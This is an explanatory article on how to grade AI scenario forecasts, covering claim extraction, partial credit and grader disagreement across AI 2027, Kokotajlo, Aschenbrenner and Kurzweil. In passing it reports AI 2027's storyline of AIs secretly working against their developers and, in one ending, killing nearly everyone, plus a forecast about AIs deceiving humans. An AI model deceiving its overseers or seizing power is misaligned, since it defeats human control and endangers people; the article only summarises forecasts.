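# How to grade AI scenario forecasts: vague, conditional and mistimed predictions

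## What is a scenario forecast, and what is there to grade?

A scenario forecast is a dated narrative of one possible future in which the authors give their best guess at each step. A section headed "Late 2026", for example, might describe in the present tense what AI systems can do by then, which company leads, how governments have reacted and how the job market has changed. Some of the best-known forecasts about AI take this form or borrow from it. Several of the years they cover have now passed, so anyone can compare them with what happened, but people who grade the same text give it different scores.

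Most organised forecasting uses smaller units than a scenario. On Metaculus, a website where forecasters build a public record of their accuracy, the unit is a question, such as whether Brent crude oil would top $140 a barrel before May 2022. Forecasters answer with a probability. The question has a date and a rule for deciding afterwards whether the event happened. Forecasters call that decision the resolution. Metaculus' *Question Template* has separate slots for the resolution criteria, sources, fine print and closing date. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of what to avoid, and suggests asking instead for the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050.

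The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, acknowledged in a class that Edge (2015) published that questions a tournament can resolve rigorously "have to be micro", although he wanted them to bear on big ones. Scenario writers address the big question directly, but a typical sentence in a scenario has a rough date, no probability and no rule for telling whether it came true, so whoever grades the scenario later has to supply that rule.

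### Three examples

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, posted *What 2026 Looks Like* on the forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote it for a workshop on vignettes, short imagined accounts of how the future might go. It has one chapter for each year from 2022 to 2026 and covers chatbots, chip shortages, propaganda and much else. He aimed to write the most realistic detailed history of the future he could, and he hoped others would write their own so that his colleagues could use the collection to discuss strategy.

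Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is only partly a story. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published it in June 2024 as a 165-page series of essays. He argues from trends in the computing power behind the leading models and the efficiency of algorithms. Each grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, for a combined tenfold gain, and turning chatbots into agents adds more. He concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do knowledge work at least as well as people, is "strikingly plausible" by 2027. The chapter closest to a scenario is *The Project*, on how the US government gets involved. In it, AI brings big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by about 2025 or 2026, the mood in Washington becomes sombre around 2026 or 2027, and there is some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner calls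 his main claim there descriptive, so it is fair to grade it. But he moves between "plausible", "I expect" and "will", and a grader has to decide whether these mark different degrees of confidence.

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Kokotajlo had promised a sequel in 2021, and after joining and leaving OpenAI he founded this nonprofit to produce it, as the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025). In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AIs that speed up AI research, leading by the end of 2027 to superintelligence, AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The story splits into two endings after staff find signs that one of their AIs is working against them. In the "race" ending, the company presses on and the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone, while in the "slowdown" ending humans keep control. *AI 2027*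 recommends neither ending and states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy."

*AI 2027* has two endings, which is odd for a forecast because at most one of them can happen. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained why in Filan's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The team thought the race ending was more likely, but they also wanted to work out what success would look like, and they feared that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were.

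The AI Futures Project's *Research* page lists five appendices to the story, which forecast computing power, timelines, the speed of "takeoff" from expert coding to superintelligence, the goals AIs will have, and security. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI that finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer, and that a company can run on 5% of its computing budget with 30 copies for every human research engineer. This system arrives in March 2027 in the story. Lifland's overall forecast in the appendix has a median of 2030, meaning he thought it 50% likely to arrive by then, and an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. The story used the year its authors thought most likely, but their medians were later. A grader can therefore judge the group on either the story or the numerical forecasts, which differ by years.

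### How such a story gets written

Kokotajlo explains in *What 2026 Looks Like* that he wrote a history of 2022, supposed that it had happened, asked what would follow in 2023, and repeated this up to 2026. Later chapters therefore depend on earlier ones. For example, AIs learn to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in the 2025 chapter, and companies then use "the technology developed for Diplomacy" in the 2026 chapter to build the first AI assistants that do serious work.

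The AI Futures Project wrote its scenario in the same way, first up to mid-2025, then through the next period, and on to an ending. The team then discarded the draft and started again. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out the development of AGI, and on comments from more than 100 people. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called the result "rigorously researched science fiction", with best guesses as plot points. Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them engaging, and on the website the team credits him with "the fun parts of the story". This makes grading slightly harder, because a grader cannot always tell whether a vivid detail is a forecast or was added to keep the reader interested.

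A scenario that follows the "best guess at each step" can leave out events that will probably happen at some point. Suppose, as Lifland did in the interview with Filan, that each month carries a 3% chance of some very strange event. An author who always picks the likeliest course for each month will write a story with no strange events. Yet over two years, if the months are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so the uneventful story is more likely to be wrong than right. Lifland said the team tried, perhaps not hard enough, to avoid this by including some things they thought individually unlikely. For the goals that the AIs end up with, they chose one specific hypothesis to which he recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20%. On the largest points, such as the timing and the government's involvement, they wrote what they considered most likely, but the formatting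 doesn't distinguish these points from the unlikely ones.

Kokotajlo gave several reasons in 2021 for writing this way. Working through a concrete example can show its author that a possibility is more or less plausible than it seemed. Serious discussion of the future is mostly abstract, and two people can use a phrase like "multipolar takeoff" (many AI powers rising at once) while picturing quite different events. Most storytellers also choose the ending first and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events unfold from the present forward. He also wanted more detail than the researcher Paul Christiano had put into earlier stories about AI disaster, which contained no dates or other numbers. Including them is what makes his own story gradable. In Collier's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he added the example that he thought to ask how chatbots would come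 to understand themselves only because the question came up as he wrote the story.

He never presented the story as likely to come true in full. He said in 2021 that writing it had made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future", and that he expected reality to diverge from it quickly. He told Collier that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few targeted claims, and that he sees stories as a complement to ordinary forecasting. Because the whole story will almost certainly not come true, it is more useful to grade its parts.

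### Five steps from a story to a score

Grading the parts takes five steps:

1. Pick out the claims in the text that count as predictions.
2. Fix what each claim means. Where the wording is loose, this requires an operationalisation, a measurable test that stands in for the claim.
3. Find out what happened.
4. Assign each claim a grade, which may be a hit, a miss or partial credit, a score somewhere between the two.
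5. Combine the grades into a result for the whole story.

Graders can disagree at every step, as one sentence from the mid-2025 chapter of *AI 2027* shows. The scenario describes coding AIs that "increasingly look like autonomous agents rather than mere assistants". They take instructions "via Slack or Teams", two workplace chat programs, and make "substantial code changes on their own, sometimes saving hours or even days".

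Graders could count the predictions in that passage differently. One might see a single claim about autonomy and treat the chat programs as background detail, while another might count four claims: the autonomy, the chat programs, the size of the changes and the time saved. Graders also have to decide which of the surrounding text to leave out. The sentence just before the passage on 2025 describes the AIs of 2024, so it isn't a prediction. Later there is a long explanation of how companies train language models. The AI Futures Project's review of its own work, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), notes that this part was already true on publication and was therefore an easy prediction. Counting such passages makes it easier for the forecast to score well.

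The meaning of the passage is also unclear. "Taking instructions via Slack or Teams" might require only that some company sells an agent with that feature, which is easy to satisfy, or that a good share of programmers' requests go through chat, which is hard. It might also mean that people now hand work to an AI as they would to a colleague, in which case it hardly matters which program they use. The passage gives no number of lines for "substantial" and no comparison for "saving days", which could be measured against a programmer working alone or one with the AI tools of 2024. The deadline is unclear too, because the chapter heading reads "Mid 2025" while the passage refers to 2025.

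Suppose two graders agree to measure the share of requests that go through chat. Most of the data they need is held by the companies that run the agents and the chat programs, so they use whatever is public. For this passage, the AI Futures Project quoted a September 2025 statement that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year and that its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. That is good evidence that programmers wanted a coding agent, but it is irrelevant to chat programs and only slightly relevant to whether anyone saved a day.

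Graders can agree on the facts and still disagree on the grade. The group graded by what it called the spirit of the prediction, though it acknowledged that it did not see an especially large amount of use in Slack or Teams. A stricter grader could mark the part about Slack or Teams as a miss and the rest as a hit.

The last step, weighting the predictions, is the least visible. A grader who splits the sentence into four predictions gives it four times the weight of a grader who leaves it whole. The AI Futures Project gave it no weight in the average, which included only quantitative predictions, and discussed the others in a written commentary. Seven of the fifteen quantitative predictions concerned computing power, which the group considers less central than other areas. A plain average would have mostly reflected those seven, so the group averaged over categories instead. That choice is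 defensible, and a wish to look good can't explain it because it lowered the result, but another grader could have chosen differently.

### What the grade is for

Graders can settle some of these disputes by saying what the grade is for. One purpose is to judge the forecasters, usually to decide how far to trust their next forecast. *AI 2027* invites this in its introduction, saying that concrete predictions make it possible to "evaluate years later who was right". Difficulty matters for this purpose, because a correct guess that everyone else also made earns little trust. Comparison with other forecasts matters too. In 2021 Kokotajlo demanded that anyone who later held his errors against his judgement produce their own story from the same year, equally detailed and more accurate. His concern about hindsight is fair, but the demand excludes almost everybody, including a critic who had written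 down five good probabilities and no story. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, which would at least give future graders something to compare.

A second purpose of grading is to update the forecast. The AI Futures Project describes the procedure in a footnote to its grading. Forecasters write a detailed trajectory, wait, and then check whether events are roughly on track. If they are, the forecasters estimate how fast events are moving relative to the story and shift the remaining dates to match. Praise and blame are irrelevant for this purpose, and a prediction that failed by a known margin is more useful than a vague one that succeeded. The prediction about Slack is nearly useless here, while a measurement of the hours that agents save would be very useful.

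The third purpose is to test a theory. *AI 2027* rests on the causal claim that AIs which are good at coding speed up AI research, which produces better AIs, which speed it up further. But it says that its chapters up to the end of 2026 come mostly from extrapolating straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, and that this feedback loop starts to change those trends only in 2027. Finding every sentence about 2025 correct would therefore be a thorough test of the extrapolations but would hardly test the feedback loop.

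## How much credit should a partly right prediction get?

Graders can disagree about both the denominator and the numerator of a hit rate. They may count different numbers of predictions in the text, and they may give different amounts of credit to predictions that came true in some respects and failed in others.

### Finding the predictions

Jonny Spicer, in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), graded the first three chapters of Kokotajlo's story, which cover 2022 to 2024. He included anything he could reasonably state as a meaningful prediction, with or without numbers, and ended up with 35. He turned the sentence "The hype is building" into "In 2022, the hype is building" and gave it the same weight as the forecast that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5×10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Readers can check the training-run forecast against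 estimates, but it is hard to say what would have shown that the hype was not building.

Spicer then gave the text to o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, to check whether it would find the same predictions. It listed 29, of which he accepted 23. He reports finding 33 himself in this part of the post. The model found two that he had overlooked. One is a remark in the 2024 chapter that the first major use of AI persuasion, in 2022, was to reduce vaccine hesitancy. The other is in an aside on the chatbot market containing the words "I predict". But the model also merged separate predictions into one, attached the year 2030 to a claim about Taiwan from the 2024 chapter, and skipped some sentences, including one saying that AIs would not yet deceive humans in any clever way.

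The number of predictions found can change even when the same reader goes through the same text again. For an earlier test in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used a newspaper article by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov in which human graders had found 14 predictions. OpenAI's GPT-4o found anywhere from 6 to 17 on different runs, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable. A later model, o1, found 12 to 17. Much of the variation that Spicer could explain came from how predictions were grouped. For example, the human graders listed a space station and a return to the moon separately, and he suspected that the model had merged both into its other predictions about space.

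Longer texts give graders more discretion over which claims to count. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reduces Aschenbrenner's 165 pages to eight major predictions, of which three are on track, one is clearly wrong, two are open and two are too early to grade. With only eight, one more claim can change the overall result. *How did Leopold do?*, which grades the same essays, at first gave little space to the rivalry between the United States and China. After a reader objected, the evaluators agreed that the rivalry was central to Aschenbrenner's thesis and added a section on it. Giving it so little space could easily have made his record look better, because the one clear miss among the eight, his forecast that open-source models would fade, bears on the same geopolitical argument.

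An online tracker credited *AI 2027* with "100% accuracy" within three and a half months of the scenario's release. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), a post from that time, objected that some of the points marked as correct were obvious.

### A rubric with two scales

Spicer took his marking scheme from Arb, a research consultancy that had used it on much older forecasts. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned that work in 2022 to find out whether thoughtful people who predict the distant future are usually wrong. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he chose Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for entertaining fiction and had no special reputation for accuracy. Arb excluded their fiction. It collected 475 files, about a third of their nonfiction, searched them for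 predictions and had contractors score the hundreds it found.

Each prediction receives two marks. Correctness is 0 for a claim that was unambiguously wrong, 1 for an ambiguous case or a near miss, and 2 for a claim that was unambiguously right. Difficulty runs from 1 to 5:

- 1 for something that was already common knowledge
- 2 for the consensus of experts
- 3 for speculation in line with a trend
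- 4 for a claim that ran ahead of the trend or was strangely detailed
- 5 for a claim that no trend pointed to

Arb multiplies the two marks to get a score it calls "smartness". The maximum is 10, and a wrong claim scores 0 whatever its difficulty.

Spicer spent about an hour applying this to Kokotajlo. He mostly trusted his intuition and ran a quick web search when he was unsure. He then changed several correctness marks after showing a draft to Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, though Lifland did not check every prediction and does not endorse every score. These are the marks by year:

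| Mark | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

Spicer printed totals of 19, 8 and 6, which add up to 33, but gave the grand total as 35. A commenter spotted the error, then added the corrected totals up to 37, when they actually come to 35.

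The average correctness has a similar problem. Spicer reports 1.43 out of 2, but his yearly marks add up to 47 points over 35 predictions, an average of 1.34, and his printed totals give 1.39. An average of 1.43 would need 50 points. He may have calculated it before or after changing some of the marks. A small disagreement over verdicts could produce this small discrepancy, since changing two from wrong to right would add four points, and only three are missing.

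Graders can reach opposite verdicts on the same prediction. Spicer named "We don't see anything substantially bigger", from the 2024 chapter, as one of the three most impressive predictions. In her 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, Collier cited the same sentence as something that didn't happen, since companies did train some bigger models in 2024, and Kokotajlo agreed. Spicer also considered the forecast of fading hype in 2024 among the worst, but a commenter on his post found it "completely on the money".

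Spicer gives Kokotajlo's predictions an average smartness score of 3.37. For comparison, he cites Arb's scores for Asimov of 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness. He calls the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average, and Kokotajlo no more than about three. Different people also graded the two sets of predictions, and difficulty is a matter of opinion.

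Dividing each man's average smartness by his average correctness gives the average difficulty of the claims that earned him credit, with fully correct claims counting twice as much as partly correct ones. This is about 2.4 for Kokotajlo, between expert consensus and speculation on trend, and about 3.0 for Asimov. Asimov's credited claims were harder, so Kokotajlo's higher average smartness came from being right more often.

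Spicer also had o3-mini mark the predictions for 2022 and 2023. Its correctness marks differed from his by 0.75 on average, which he described as huge on a scale that only goes up to 2, and its difficulty marks differed by 0.83. It also graded a prediction about 2030, even though that year had not arrived. Spicer marked 12 of the 19 predictions for 2022 and 2023 as right, 5 as ambiguous and 2 as wrong. If 0.75 is the average absolute difference, a grader who gave every prediction a 2 would have been closer to his marks, with an average difference of 0.47. The model had no web search and its knowledge ended in October 2023, so this result is a poor guide to what later models can do. Spicer thought that a system able to search might reduce the gap to about 0.2.

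### What the middle grade does to a total

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, has ended each edition since 2018 with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months. The following edition grades them as hits, partials or misses. The report defines a partial as a prediction that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition". An event might have happened on a different scale than predicted, a different actor might have driven the trend, or a quantity might have approached a threshold without crossing it. The report grades its own predictions and advises readers to treat the partials with suspicion. It publishes a reason for every grade so that readers can dispute any they find too generous.

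They have graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. They publish a strict hit rate of 48% and a rate of 57% with half credit for partials. Full credit for partials would raise the rate to 67%. Karnofsky used a fourth convention on Arb's data. He left out the ambiguous cases and divided the number of correct predictions by the total number of correct and incorrect ones. The table applies all four conventions to the same sets of marks.

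| Record | Right / partly right / wrong | Partly right earns nothing | Earns half | Earns full credit | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, all forecasts | 33 / 13 / 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% | 59% |
| State of AI Report, 2025 forecasts only | 2 / 5 / 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% | 40% |
| Spicer on Kokotajlo | 19 / 9 / 7 | 54% | 67% | 80% | 73% |
| Karnofsky on Asimov, all predictions | 23 / 14 / 29 | 35% | 45% | 56% | 44% |
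| Karnofsky on Asimov, technology only | 11 / 8 / 4 | 48% | 65% | 83% | 73% |

The way partly right predictions are scored can determine whether a forecaster seems to be getting worse. The State of AI Report made ten predictions in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. If partials get no credit, its hit rate was 50% for the first two years and then fell to 20%, the lowest in its history. If partials get full credit, the rate was 70% in all three years. The difference comes from the number of partials, which was 8 in the first 59 predictions and 5 in the latest ten. Similarly, between Kokotajlo's chapters on 2022 and 2023, the share of predictions that Spicer marked as right drops from 78% to 50%, but the share marked as at least partly right stays at about 90%.

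Readers may not notice which convention a grader has used. In July 2026 the State of AI Report's public scorecard showed "66% with partial credit" for the 59 predictions graded by then, counting each partly right prediction as a full point. The audit page showed 59% for the same predictions because it counted each partly right one as half a point.

Leaving out ambiguous predictions makes little difference on large sets, but on small ones it can hide most of the uncertainty. Karnofsky's strictest category for Asimov contains ten predictions, all difficult, dated and about technology. Five were right, one was wrong and four were ambiguous. Leaving out the four ambiguous ones gives an accuracy of 83%, although only half of the ten were clearly right.

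While a scenario is still running, some of its predictions can't be graded yet. In April 2026 the AI 2027 Tracker, an independent website, was following 53 predictions from the scenario. It listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. Counting the first three groups as successes gives a score of 27 out of 53, or 51%. Without the untestable predictions the score is 61%, and without the emerging ones as well it is 87%. If only confirmed predictions count as successes, the score is 14 out of 53, or 26%. Excluding the untestable predictions is reasonable, since they can't yet be right or wrong. Leaving out the emerging ones is harder to justify, because there is already some evidence about them. A prediction that is "on track" is still a forecast, so counting it as a success assumes that events will keep following the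 scenario.

### Several ways of being partly right

A single middle grade covers errors that have little in common. Arb's mark of 1, for example, covers both "ambiguous" cases, where the grader can't tell what happened or what the claim meant, and "near miss" cases, where the claim was close. More research might change an ambiguous case to a 0 or a 2, but it won't change a near miss.

Errors of size are the easiest to handle because the grader can report how far off the forecast was. Kokotajlo forecast that the largest training run of 2024 would take "something like" 5×10²⁵ operations. Spicer first compared this with DeepSeek's V3, at 3.5×10²⁴, which would make the forecast about 14 times too high. A commenter pointed out that Grok-2, also from 2024, had taken 3×10²⁵, and Spicer switched to that. Grok-2 is the better comparison because the forecast was about the largest run, and it makes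 Kokotajlo's figure 1.7 times too high. That is very good for a forecast made three years ahead, about a quantity that grows severalfold each year. But "something like" sets no tolerance, and a grader who required the answer to be within 50% would call it a miss.

When both the forecast and the outcome are numbers, giving their ratio is more informative than calling the forecast "partial". Kokotajlo told Collier that he had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and that the number was already in the billions. His forecast was right if read as a minimum but several times too low if read as an estimate. For *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project compared OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion with the $18 billion in the scenario, so readers can judge the difference.

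When a forecast names the wrong actor, the grade depends on how much the actor mattered to the claim. In the mid-2025 chapter of *AI 2027*, personal assistants can order a burrito on DoorDash, a food delivery app. *Checking in on AI-2027* judges that this is "panning out", because agents could by then make purchases on Shopify and Etsy, though not yet on DoorDash. That seems right, since DoorDash was only an illustration and no reader would have planned around it. Apple, however, was the subject of the State of AI Report's forecast that strong research results from Apple would speed up AI on personal devices. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025), an outside assessment, graded that forecast a no, while adding that AI on devices was growing anyway. In a discussion of its misses, the State of AI Report calls the forecast its cleanest example of the right trend with the wrong protagonist,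 although its own definition counts such a forecast as a partial.

Kokotajlo correctly forecast AI agents but was wrong about how companies would build them. He had expected that by 2025 AIs would use computers, browse the web, run for long periods and chat with people, and he told Collier that this part was correct. He had also expected companies to combine language models with an older line of research on game-playing AI and train them on games such as Diplomacy. Instead, companies trained agents on problems in mathematics, coding and web research. Meta did build a strong Diplomacy player, Cicero, but it appeared in 2022 and didn't lead to the agents.

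A grader who wants to know whether Kokotajlo can foresee what AI will do might give full marks here, since users of an agent don't care how it learned. How it learned matters more to someone who wants to use the rest of the story, because each chapter builds on the one before. A mistake about training can leave one chapter's main prediction right and still make a later one wrong. Kokotajlo gave games a large part in training, and he also expected assistants that would play video games with their users, which did not happen. He told Collier that he had overlooked the cost of the computing a model needs to follow a game's images, and that a Minecraft companion would bring in little revenue. When a reader of Spicer's evaluation asked what Kokotajlo would change about his chapters on 2025 and 2026, he first named the emphasis on games.

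Kokotajlo's prediction of an ideologically divided internet is harder to grade. In his story, AI makes propaganda and censorship more effective, and by 2026 Western liberals and conservatives have moved to entirely separate sets of online services. Commenting on Spicer's post in 2025, he noted that Elon Musk had bought Twitter and Donald Trump had founded Truth Social, and joked that things were perhaps "basically on track", but he also noted that many people on the left had stayed on Twitter. A year later he told Collier that the prediction had failed.

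The later verdict is the better one, even though the internet did split to some extent. Collier observed that AI causes the split in the story, and that AI had changed the flow of information much less than many people had expected. Kokotajlo conceded that the new platforms had not needed "the technological push". The forecast about agents was mainly about what the AIs would be able to do, and the games were a guess about how companies would produce them. But the forecast about the internet was about the effect of AI, so new platforms that would have appeared without AI are weak evidence for it.

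Graders also use the middle grade for claims that are only half decided. The State of AI Report predicted that opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway certain elections in 2026. The opposition became a major campaign issue, but State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) came out before the November vote. The effect on the results was still unknown, so the authors graded the prediction a partial. Their own definition of a partial requires a failed condition, and none had failed yet. "Right so far, with one part open" would have been more accurate, and readers would have known to expect a final verdict.

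### One claim or three

Splitting a claim into its parts avoids some of these problems. From a sentence in Kokotajlo's chapter on 2023, o3-mini produced a single prediction that the biggest models of that year would have half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), train for a year, and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose a grader finds the size and cost right but the duration wrong. If the sentence is graded as a whole, it scores 0% under strict grading and 50% with half credit. If the three parts are graded separately, it has two hits and a miss, or 67%.

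Strictly grading grouped claims as a unit systematically lowers a forecaster's hit rate. If a forecaster writes claims in groups of three, and each claim independently has a 70% chance of being right, a grader who requires all three to be right will report a hit rate of about 34% (0.7³). A grader who scores each claim separately will report 70%. Giving half credit to groups with one or two correct claims produces a score of about 66%, close to the 70% for separate claims.

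Half credit is not always so close to the share of claims that were right. If a sentence makes ten claims and each has only a 30% chance of being right, at least one will be right 97% of the time and all ten almost never. The forecaster will get half a point for nearly every sentence and score 49%, even though 70% of the claims were wrong. When a grader gives half credit for anything partly right, long sentences move every forecaster's score towards 50%.

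In 1986 Clarke wrote that by 2019 the descendants of factory robots would have moved up to better jobs, and he listed six. Arb's data on Clarke splits that sentence into at least five predictions. Arb marked undersea explorers, heavy-construction workers, crime fighters and inspectors of nuclear power plants as right, and "cybernetic companions" as wrong. With their difficulty marks, the five average 4.4 for smartness and count as five predictions, whereas the whole sentence, graded as a single near miss of difficulty 3, would have scored 3 and counted once.

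Splitting a prediction works best when some parts could come true and others fail. The use of robots to inspect reactors is weak evidence about their use as companions, so it makes sense to grade the two separately. A model's size and the length of its training largely determine its cost, so a forecaster who gets the first two right will usually get the third right too, and giving credit for all three would reward one insight three times. A forecaster who misjudges the size is likely to be penalised twice for the same mistake. It is safer to divide the text before looking up what happened, when nobody knows which division would give the forecaster a higher score.

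### Does partial credit reward vagueness?

The main argument for partial credit is that it preserves information. If graders can only record hits and misses, a forecast that falls short by 2% gets the same grade as one that was completely wrong, and anyone who wants to correct the forecast needs to know the difference. A middle grade also makes doubtful cases visible. Without one, graders have to call each doubtful case a hit or a miss, and the total hides which way they leaned. Karnofsky mentions assessments of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions that used "weakly true" and "weakly false", which at least show the direction in which the graders leaned.

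The argument against half credit is that it rewards vagueness. Suppose a precise forecast has a 31% chance of coming true and otherwise scores zero. It is worth 0.31 points on average. If the forecaster makes it vague enough that some part is bound to look right, half credit makes it worth 0.5. A forecaster who cared only about the score would blur every claim that had less than an even chance, and these are often the ones most worth hearing. The State of AI Report defends its own misses with a similar argument, that a forecaster could score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen, but nobody would learn anything from those predictions.

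Arb's difficulty marks are meant to deal with this, and they do stop the crudest padding. If Kokotajlo had added ten correct claims to his story that were already common knowledge, his average correctness would have risen from 1.43 to 1.56. But each claim would have scored only 2 for smartness, so his average smartness would have fallen from 3.37 to 3.07. Slightly better padding still works. A correct claim that merely repeats the expert consensus scores 2 × 2 = 4, which is more than the average for Kokotajlo or Asimov. Ten of those would have raised Kokotajlo's average smartness to 3.51. Adding up how far each claim beat the consensus would avoid this, since a claim that only matched the consensus would add nothing.

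The difficulty marks correct less for vagueness. Clarke wrote in 1986 that, with the military paying for robots, people should start worrying about "a higher level of values". Arb marked this as correct with a difficulty of 3, which earns 6 points out of 10, though the grader noted that it was "almost too vague to mean anything". Clarke's claim that television would remain the greatest source of lowest-common-denominator programming got a 1 for correctness, though the grader called it "essentially unfalsifiable". In both cases the grader saw the problem but had no way to include it in the score. A vague claim can seem difficult because its subject is unusual, even when hardly any outcome would have counted against it.

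Multiplication also hides how bad a miss was, because a forecaster gets 0 for being wrong about something easy and also for being wrong about something nobody could have known. Spicer pointed out that every prediction he marked as wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. Arb has a separate column for "embarrassment", where misses on easy claims score higher. Even so, the low end of the difficulty scale is an awkward fit for false claims. Clarke imagined a man starting "antideath hormone therapy" in 2002, and Arb marked this as wrong but gave it a difficulty of 1, the mark for things already generally known.

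The marks are also subjective, and people assign them after the event, when it is hard to remember how strange a correct prediction once sounded. In 1964, Clarke predicted that people would be able to do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as they could from London. Arb lowered the difficulty of this prediction from at least 4 to 3, which removed it from the category of difficult predictions. Karnofsky objected, as he thought it was more impressive than any prediction that remained in that category.

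Some evidence suggests that the difficulty marks are still useful. If hindsight had badly distorted them, Arb's graders would probably have rated the failures as far-fetched and the successes as obvious. Instead, they rated correct predictions as difficult more often than incorrect ones (11% versus 7% for Clarke, and 43% versus 38% for Asimov). The marks also separate the three writers more clearly than plain hit rates do. By Karnofsky's count, Asimov was right on 44% of all his predictions and 48% of the difficult ones, while Heinlein was right on 32% of all his and 6% of the difficult ones.

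A better measure of difficulty is what other people expected beforehand. One way to get it is to set two targets. For each of five subjects, including mathematics and video, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) names an easier task that AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If an AI completes the first but not the second, the result is within the expected range, and the grader doesn't need a middle grade to record that.

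An outsider can also supply the expected score. When the State of AI Report published its ten predictions for 2026, *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* recorded an estimate from GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, that 3.1 of them would come true. The post's author thought that five would deserve kudos and seven would be great. There were two hits, five partials and three misses. If partials get half credit, the score is 4.5, just short of kudos, and if they get full credit, it is seven, which counts as great. But the estimate was for predictions that came true, so the fair comparison is between 3.1 and the two hits, which makes the year slightly disappointing.

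## Who decides what loosely worded predictions meant?

The best-documented dispute over what a scenario meant concerns *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a 1999 book in which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He wrote the chapter on 2009 in the present tense and often used words such as "most", "typically" and "commonly". He later gave the chapter a score of 94%, while two groups of volunteers gave it 42% and 30%.

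Kurzweil announced the 94% in reply to the blogger Michael Anissimov, who had suggested in January 2010 that seven of the predictions for 2009 seemed wrong. Kurzweil said he had made 108 and that 89 were entirely correct, as John Rennie recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). He called another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, which brought his total to 102 out of 108. In October, Kurzweil explained his grades one by one in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He now counted 147 predictions for the same year in the same book, and he put 127 of them in the top two categories.

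Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised the volunteers because he was dissatisfied with the ratings he had found online. He first graded ten predictions himself, which he had picked at random. He judged five true to some extent and four false to some extent, and could not classify the last. Then he looked for other graders, since a single assessor is unreliable when the judgements are subjective. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, reported the results for both groups:

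| Grader | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Volunteers on Youtopia | 171 | 30% | 57% |

The rest are predictions that Kurzweil called partially correct or that the volunteers could not decide. The programmer Dan Luu later arrived at 7%, but he graded a different set of statements, taken from a list on Wikipedia.

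### How the volunteers worked

Armstrong divided the chapter into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to grade them through LessWrong and Reddit. Eighteen people offered, and nine of them graded statements. He gave each of them the statements in a different random order, so that anyone who stopped early would still have graded a random sample. One volunteer graded all 172 and another graded only 10. Of their 531 assessments on a five-point scale, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 11% "cannot decide", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false".

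About five volunteers made 204 assessments on Youtopia, a website that rewards good deeds with points. Unlike the other group, they chose which statements to grade. They worked in a shared table, where a second grader could add an opinion next to the first but not overwrite it. Their instructions were almost the same as the other group's, but left out the rule that each statement should be graded separately from its neighbours. Any of these differences might explain why they were harsher, but the study's design makes it impossible to tell which one did.

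Armstrong's overall result hardly changed when he weighted the nine volunteers equally instead of weighting each assessment equally, so the busiest volunteer did not determine the score. But graders can have similar averages while disagreeing about most of the individual statements. A commenter who looked at the raw data had the first impression that the nine disagreed with one another more than the Youtopia graders did on the 33 statements with two opinions. However, the Youtopia graders who gave second opinions were not working independently.

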